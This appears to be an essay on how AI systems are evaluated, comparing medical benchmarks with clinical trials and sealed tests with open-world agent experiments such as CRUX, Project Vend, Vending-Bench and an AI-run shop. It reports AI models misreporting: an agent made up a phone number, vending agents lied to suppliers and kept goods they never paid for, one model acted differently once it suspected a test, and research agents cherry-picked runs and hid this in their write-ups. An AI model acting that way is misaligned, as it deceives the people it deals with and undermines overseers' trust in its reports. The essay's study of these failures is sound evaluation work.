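AI models are better at some medical tasks than others. *InclusionMed* found that GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 on communicating with patients, 63.6 on clinical decisions and 56.3 on medical calculations. All ten leading models it examined scored lower on planning treatment than on assessment and diagnosis.

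These scores are a success for the evaluation framing. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into rubrics, and the models have improved on them. But in a HealthBench Professional case, the other side of the conversation is written in advance, and the model supplies only the next reply. The grade doesn't measure what anyone does after reading it. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, yet of the 388 benchmarks that *InclusionMed* considered, only 79 involved several rounds of interaction, and none of the five it kept was mainly about helping patients or the public.

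### When members of the public ask the questions

A team led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a randomised trial to test what happens when ordinary people use the models. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. The researchers gave these scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they liked. Most people in the last group used a search engine.

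Each row of the table gives the share of cases in which a person or a model named at least one relevant condition. The figures come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* by heise online.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with a participant | 65–73% |
| Participants who used a model | at most 34.5% |
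| Participants who used other sources | 47% |

Some of the accuracy was lost because participants left out information the models needed. More was lost because participants didn't reliably adopt the relevant conditions the models named. The models often mixed good advice with bad, and people struggled to tell them apart. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for participants, with or without a chatbot.

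Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal.

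Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that it was somewhat misleading to say the models did better "alone", because people with expertise had probably written those queries. Her point about the wording is fair, but it supports the study's main conclusion, because medical benchmarks also rely on questions written by experts. In 26 of the study's 30 comparisons, the models' scores on medical exam questions were higher than the results of people using the models.

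A better reason for caution is that the participants weren't ill. Someone with a stiff neck can answer a question that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The three models also dated from 2024. OpenAI says newer models are better at asking for missing context, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication with them. The 34.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well people do with chatbots today, but much stronger evidence that a model's high score when tested alone doesn't guarantee good results for the people who use it.

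The closest follow-up, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The others interviewed them, using either the questions doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. They were right in roughly three-quarters of cases, meaning that one of the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses matched what a health professional had told the user. Independent clinicians who read the same conversations did significantly worse than the chatbot.

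Better interviewing recovers much of the information that people leave out, which should help fix the problem. But Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's list of diagnoses. They didn't score what users concluded from it, which is where the Oxford participants lost most of their accuracy. The chatbot also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis that the researchers could compare with the chatbot's suggestions.

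An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The models scored 63.6% in an exam-style format and 70.1% when similar problems were phrased the way a patient would write them. The messages came from researchers, so the results are little evidence of how well patients would understand the replies.

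Doctors also have difficulty working with a model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than AI alone. It also cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations of the advice. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how well its own doctors will work with it, and it can't learn that from separate scores for the model and the doctors.

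### Waiting for the cancers that screening missed

Breast screening trials can measure something closer to patients' health. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a trial there, a single radiologist working with AI read about 90% of examinations in the AI group. The trial randomised 105,915 women, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

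A higher detection rate doesn't prove that the AI group was better off. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness, and a woman who learns of one may have surgery she didn't need. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. An interval cancer may be one the radiologists missed, so having fewer of them suggests that screening caught dangerous cancers earlier. But researchers can't finish counting them until the next screening is due.

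Gommers and colleagues published this analysis in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, and standard reading detected 73.8%. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The first result looks much more impressive than the second, although they come from the same women. The percentage detected is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, which was 80.5% of the total, so the total was about 8.0 and about 1.6 were interval cancers. With standard reading, the total was about 6.8, of which about 1.8 were interval cancers. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been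 found before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra detections were probably a real benefit, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable inference from the kind of tumours found, but to learn whether women live longer, researchers would have to count deaths from breast cancer over many years.

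They would also need many more women. For rare events, a common approximation is that each group needs about 16/(p × r²) people, where p is the share who normally have the event and r is the proportional reduction the researchers hope to detect. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting that reduction if it is real. For interval cancers, p is about 0.0018, so detecting a 12% reduction would take over 600,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as in the Swedish trial. Deaths within a few years are even rarer, so detecting the same proportional reduction in deaths would take more women still.

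The Swedish trial was designed to check that screening with AI was not worse than standard reading, and its result is still useful to a health service, which could do about the same job with far less of its radiologists' time. But an engineer who used the detection rate as a grader could raise it by having the system flag every slow-growing cancer, whether or not finding it helped anyone.

### Plans that look better on paper

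The detection rate is what medical researchers often call a surrogate, a quick measure that stands in for a slow one. A surrogate is useful only if treatments that improve it also improve the outcome people care about, and a study in Nigeria shows how that condition can fail.

For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with two clinics in the city of Kano in early 2025. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

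Health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. On those measures alone, the study would have been a success for the AI, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. Health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and detected no more cases of these conditions.

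Reviewers who only have the health worker's note can check whether the plan fits the symptoms in it. If the health worker never asked about a cough, it won't be in the note, so neither the model nor the reviewer can take it into account. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved only slightly. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

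The physicians on site could also have been wrong, and a newer model might have given better advice. But the disagreement matters for medical AI in general, because someone grading a written answer against a rubric has even less information about the patient than these reviewers had.

### Testing an assistant in working clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has evaluated AI during routine care more extensively than almost anyone else. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they typed. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert that officers had to acknowledge before continuing.

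In early 2025 Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from this period. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors, so a developer relying on this grader would have expected a larger benefit than the physicians found. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

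OpenAI funded that study and took part in the analysis. A mostly separate team then ran a larger test of patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts decided which patients had treatment failure within 14 days.

The notes were again better with AI. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and documentation appropriate. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

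The trial was too small to settle this. By the approximation used above, a trial with about 4,650 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2% could reliably detect only a reduction in failures of around 40%. Hospital admissions and deaths are more important and easier to define, but only 31 patients were admitted or died. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

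Two weeks may also be too short. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, and that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". A child with such a defect could seem well enough two weeks later, so the trial's main measure might not capture this important benefit.

Testing the tool in real clinics still showed things that no set of written questions would have. Experts judged about 92% of a sample of the model's red-alert outputs to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. During the earlier rollout, Penda found that the tool responded much more slowly when it sent many requests to the model at once, and its engineers reworked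 the code to get the average response time below three seconds.

For the first month of that rollout, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues could measure this because the software also ran silently for the control group and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Penda then appointed respected clinicians to coach their colleagues and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of unresolved alerts fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The model was the same throughout, so a score based on the clinic's results measures the model, software, staff and management together. This is the right thing to measure, because patients are affected by all of them. But the score is hard to use for training, because an engineer can't tell from a bad result whether to change the model,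 the threshold for alerts or the coaching.

Medicine therefore supports the claim that people can build a valid grader, but not that the grader is usable for training. Wei's law requires checks that take seconds. The trial of AI Consult took three months of enrolment to produce a single result for one version of the tool, and Nature Medicine accepted the paper almost a year later, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Even the trial in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which tested whether an AI agent helps people prepare for an appointment, ran for six months.

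Penda's experience suggests how to make this cheaper. It recorded nearly 88,000 visits in eleven weeks, so a large network could find 100,000 patients fairly quickly. Learning what happened to them is harder. Routine follow-up calls reached only about 38% of patients in the earlier study, whereas the trial, which had dedicated research staff, lost track of fewer than 1%. A network that could reliably follow up with its patients could give each new model to a random half of its clinicians and compare the results. It would still get only a few scores a year, so developers will have to keep training medical models on rubrics and use these trials to check whether models with better rubric scores also make patients healthier.

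## Publishing an app and running a shop: tasks done in the real world

The clinic trials in Kenya needed thousands of patients and several months to test one tool. Researchers can learn how an AI system behaves outside a test with fewer resources by giving one agent a single long task that involves real customers or officials and reading the record of what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly, and for the first one they asked an agent to publish an iPhone app.

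### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app, which guides people through breathing exercises, because they wanted to know whether an agent could handle the bureaucracy of publishing software. Apple requires developers to sign an app with a digital certificate, post a privacy policy on a public website, supply screenshots, fill in compliance questionnaires and respond to any objections from its reviewers. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in a program called OpenClaw, could use a Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. It would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, and whether the agent should have managed without the help.

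After two practice runs that stopped before submission, the agent wrote the app, posted the policy, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times, and four of these weren't the agent's fault. OpenClaw crashed once, for example, and Apple prevents software from clicking through certain login prompts. The one avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. After a team member prompted it to look again, it found a stored key that let it continue without logging in.

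The researchers discovered another failure only when they read the logs. The agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, although it asked for help with the login details in the same run. They had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so App Store approval is a less demanding standard than the one in the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the work.

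The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest paid for checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to smaller helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

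A spammer could use the same set-up repeatedly, so Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published. They also point out that the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections.

### How a benchmark can be wrong in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is, because any task specified precisely enough to test is also precise enough to train for. This is close to Wei's law, but Wei concludes that AI will master whatever people can easily check, while Kapoor and colleagues conclude that a high score on such a task is poor evidence about neighbouring tasks that nobody has specified. Both can be right. For example, an agent might practise on thousands of forms whose instructions contain every answer and still not learn to ask when an answer is missing.

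Benchmarks can also make AI look less capable than it is. One reason is that agents run into obstacles that have little to do with the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) or a limit on how often they can use a website. If each step of a twenty-step task has a 3% chance of such an obstacle, an agent that does everything else perfectly will still fail 46% of the time without help. The researchers could help their agent past these problems because they were watching a single run, but nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks.

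Budgets also lead designers to choose shorter tasks and set lower limits. If each task cost as much as the app, a 500-task benchmark would cost half a million dollars for every model tested. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. For early warning of new abilities, Kapoor and colleagues care more about the best an agent can do with generous resources than about its average performance, since an ability that is expensive and unreliable today may soon be common.

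People could explain away almost any score by arguing that it may be too high or too low. This argument is useful only when someone identifies the specific obstacle or shortcut that distorted the result, usually by reading the logs.

Kapoor and colleagues list five dimensions that separate open-world evaluations from benchmarks.

- Openness: the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, not a sealed-off copy of them.
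- Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- Number of tasks: there are few enough for people to study each one closely.
- Human intervention: people may help the agent past obstacles that the evaluation isn't about.
- Method: the main result comes from a detailed reading of what the agent did, not from an average score.

No single dimension decides whether an evaluation is open-world. Carlini's compiler project took place in a sealed-off environment, but the paper counts it as open-world because it was one long task that people examined in detail. GDPval is close to an open-world evaluation when human experts grade it, but much more like an ordinary benchmark when a model does.

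The method has serious weaknesses, which they admit. It can't rank models reliably. If one agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and another 50%, a single run of each will put the better agent ahead only 40% of the time. They will tie half the time, and the worse agent will win the remaining 10%. One success is also weak evidence of how reliable an agent is, since at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only success rates below 5%.

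Other researchers can't repeat such a run exactly, because websites change and later agents may find an account of the experiment online. Publishing the logs, as CRUX did, lets outsiders check the analysis, but the logs of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so even careful readers will miss things. Dividing the credit between an agent and the people who helped it can also be hard. The count of one avoidable intervention depends on a decision to treat the OpenClaw crash as a technical fault, and Kapoor and colleagues describe that decision as a judgement call.

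### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Running a shop is a good case for comparing a benchmark with the real world, because Andon Labs, a company that studies the safety of AI agents, has done both. It began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run lasts for more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up.

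In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the workplace messaging service Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* concludes that the company would not have hired Claudius. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Another employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Metal cubes then became popular with customers, and Claudius sold them for less than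 it had paid. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

Around 1 April, Claudius claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent many alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team.

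Models had also melted down in the simulation, which gave some warning of this episode but none about the discounts. Vending-Bench calculates sales with a formula based on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so no customers send messages asking for 25% off. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because its training had made it eager to help, a weakness that could hardly show up in that simulation. Customers also learned from each discount to ask for another, which is the kind of connection between tasks that Yao complained benchmarks leave out.

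### New managers and new tricks

The shop did better in its second phase, after Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools, including a display of what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), says that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of this phase, when there were machines in San Francisco, New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

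Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item. The chief executive would have looked successful if measured only by the number of discounts. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the new chief executive.

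Customers kept finding weaknesses that no one had thought to test. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the set-up, the agent was even easier to exploit. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

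Andon Labs put some of these lessons into a new simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. This is how the evaluation framing is supposed to work, with designers adding what a real deployment shows the test has missed. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. By September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, was finishing the year with an average of $15,515.

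### How the simulated money was made

A bank balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it never paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number.

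An agent doesn't have to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. But the score penalizes a lie only if it loses the agent money within the year. A real business that lied to its suppliers could lose them or end up in court.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays an account from Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was being tested and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and came 12th.

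Kapoor and colleagues told the CRUX agent about the evaluation, partly because they reasoned that success proves an ability whether or not an agent knows it is being tested. They are right about success, but Fable 5.2's result suggests that a failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed because it suspected a test. Fable 5.2's low rank is probably weak evidence of how well it would run a business with real suppliers.

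### A shop on Union Street and fifteen small businesses

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office machine led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. The most ambitious is Andon Market in San Francisco. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna hired staff and chose the stock. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

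By September only $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Luna had also been slow to deal with an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

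These results are weaker evidence than they look. New shops often lose money at first, and nobody opened a similar one with a human manager for comparison. Luna also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which isn't among the top ten models in the simulation. It is also hard to tell how much of the shop's performance is due to Luna and how much to its staff. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted on Slashdot, that he felt almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist."

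The newest experiment uses stronger models and allows no human help. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each of three models started five businesses on 30 November with $1,000 apiece. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All fifteen businesses lost money.

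| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Fable 5.2, which had done poorly in the simulation, made eleven of the twelve sales, but that is far too few to show that it is better at business.

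Although profit is an excellent measure of a business over several years, it is a bad one over 77 hours because almost every business has to spend money before it earns any. Training a model on these scores would mostly teach it not to spend.

### Whether an agent needs a grader to pursue profit

Waiting longer would fix the measure but make it useless for training, which takes thousands of rounds of attempts. A single round of sixteen shops, each with Luna's budget, would cost $1.6 million and take a year. The developer also couldn't reset the street and the customers for the next round.

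In debates over whether AI could automate research on its own safety, some people argue that a lack of good graders is seldom a serious obstacle, because a capable agent can pursue a distant goal without ever having trained on it. People reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. Suppose the owner of an AI gives it $100,000 and promises a reward if it turns this into $1 billion. Once the money arrives, lawyers and accountants spend a year looking for fraud before the owner grants the reward. The owner doesn't need to be good at judging business plans. Most failures also become obvious with time. For example, a company with a bad head of marketing will notice that it has no new customers. On this view, the lack of good graders is a serious obstacle only for unusual work such as designing bridges, where mistakes may stay hidden until a disaster.

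The argument assumes an agent that can plan over years and cares about the reward at the end. If developers can build one, the conclusion mostly follows, but the example of human founders doesn't show how to build it. Luna had a clear, distant goal, but few people wanted to visit the shop it ran. Andon Labs' co-founder Backlund, quoted in *When an AI agent opens a new store*, said Luna could do all the separate tasks of running a shop, but "maybe there's something more strategic" it lacked.

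Project Vend offers some evidence that business skill can improve without a grader for business. Anthropic didn't train a special shopkeeping model for the second phase, yet the shop did much better than in the first. The shop got new tools and procedures along with the new models, though, so it is unclear how much the models contributed.

The year of checking is also harder than it sounds. Accountants could easily confirm that the money was in the bank, but the books of a business run like Opus 5.5's vending machine would show only that it had bought its stock cheaply. The accountants would have to compare its emails with what it had really paid to find out that it had lied. An owner who rewarded whatever passed an ordinary audit would reward some agents for dishonesty that the auditors had missed.

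The argument still weakens the claim that building a grader is the main difficulty left. Shopkeepers have been able to measure profit for centuries, but that hasn't made running a shop easy. A defender of the evaluation framing would answer that AI needs a faster measure that predicts profit early enough to train on. But predicting in the first week which shops will succeed would already require much of the knowledge that Luna lacks.

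### Reading the logs

CRUX's app experiment was an evaluation even in the strict sense, with a task, conditions and a scoring rule. The agent succeeded under that rule, with one avoidable intervention, but the rule didn't cover the invented telephone number. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company similarly monitored the agents running its real vending machines, which then had over 500 users. The company looked at how well the agents did their job and also watched for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving people or scamming customers.

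Reading logs can be part of the evaluation framing, since it is how people find out what to score. Once they notice an invented telephone number, they can add a check for invented contact details, and an AI model can apply it to every later run. Vending-Bench 2 shows that this helps. But a check for false telephone numbers wouldn't have caught the onion contract. And once a check becomes part of training, it is no longer good evidence of how an agent will behave in situations that nobody has listed. So somebody has to keep giving agents new tasks and reading their logs.

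Close reading is therefore a limited concession that scores can't do everything. Nobody can read a thousand attempts closely enough to use the results for training, and Kapoor and colleagues present the method as an addition to benchmarks, not a replacement. It also doesn't show that success at these tasks can't be scored, since profit is still a measure that a shop's owner will care about.

Readers can also judge the same result differently. Carlini's compiler impressed people who compared it with earlier AI work, because it compressed months of expert work into days, but disappointed those who compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. To prevent such confusion, Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which ability they are measuring and what would follow from a successful run. For Andon Market, it would have been useful to estimate how much a competent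 human manager would lose in the first six months. Without that estimate, it is hard to say how badly Luna has done by spending $40,000.

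## AI research: choosing questions and judging results

Karpathy's coding agent could run 700 experiments in two days because Karpathy had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Researchers make decisions like these throughout a project as they choose a problem, decide which experiments are worth running, and interpret the results. AI researchers call the ability to do this well "research taste". If people could evaluate research taste, they could train AI systems on it, and those systems might then take over much of the work of improving AI.

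### Racing models against experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) describe a benchmark meant to measure part of research taste. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that isn't in the benchmark. That task starts with about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The researcher picks 500 million of them to train a small language model, which then has to predict good-quality text in each language. All nine languages count equally, although the collection has nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher therefore has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, and whether to throw out the bad ones when there are so few.

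The model under test describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The model then designs the next experiment. It can continue until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or until 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits as the models. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

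The benchmark compares each model with the best expert attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, which hardly affected the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) agree that improvement is rapid and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

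A model can have a multiplier of 2.3 even if its results are only slightly better than an expert's, because more computing usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of computing time raises an expert's score by 7%. A model that scored 9% higher than the expert at every point would then reach the expert's final score 2.3 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how long the models took to reach them. Those scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. So the recent acceleration is only in how soon models reach a good result.

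### What had to be settled beforehand

Before they could measure anything, Jaffe and Sherburn had to settle the problem, the data, the scoring rule, the computing budget and who would write the code. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and a person tried to cheat on it before anyone used it. They chose tasks on which an expert could far outscore a simple solution within 40 hours, but nobody could come close to the best possible score. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. The tasks meet Wei's conditions for a verifiable task because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to. They acknowledge that models may therefore look better on these tasks than they would at real AI research, where researchers usually have to invent their own measure of progress.

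The study tested how much this matters by withholding the scoring rule on four of the tasks. The models knew their work would be scored on hidden data, but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scoring rule. Still, this test is the study's best evidence on what happens when nobody supplies the grader.

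Both models wrote their own graders in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of the training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good evaluation was part of the research, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

TasteVal also shows that its tasks needed little invention. An AI model sorted 540 of the submissions by originality and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. They tuned known recipes in 20% of their submissions, combined published methods in 72%, and modified a published method in 8%. The lack of invention therefore doesn't suggest that the models are less creative than people. A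 task on which an expert can do well with 40 hours on one chip probably doesn't require a new idea.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at recognising when a result means nothing, which matters a great deal in research. In the strongest human runs, the expert began by measuring how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

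### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly (summarised in Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 GPU hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The models had no internet access, and their methods had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but neither model had seen the paper.

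On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' own write-ups made the work look much better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results, so chance alone could make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Epoch's researchers had to check everything themselves, which reduced the benefit of using AI.

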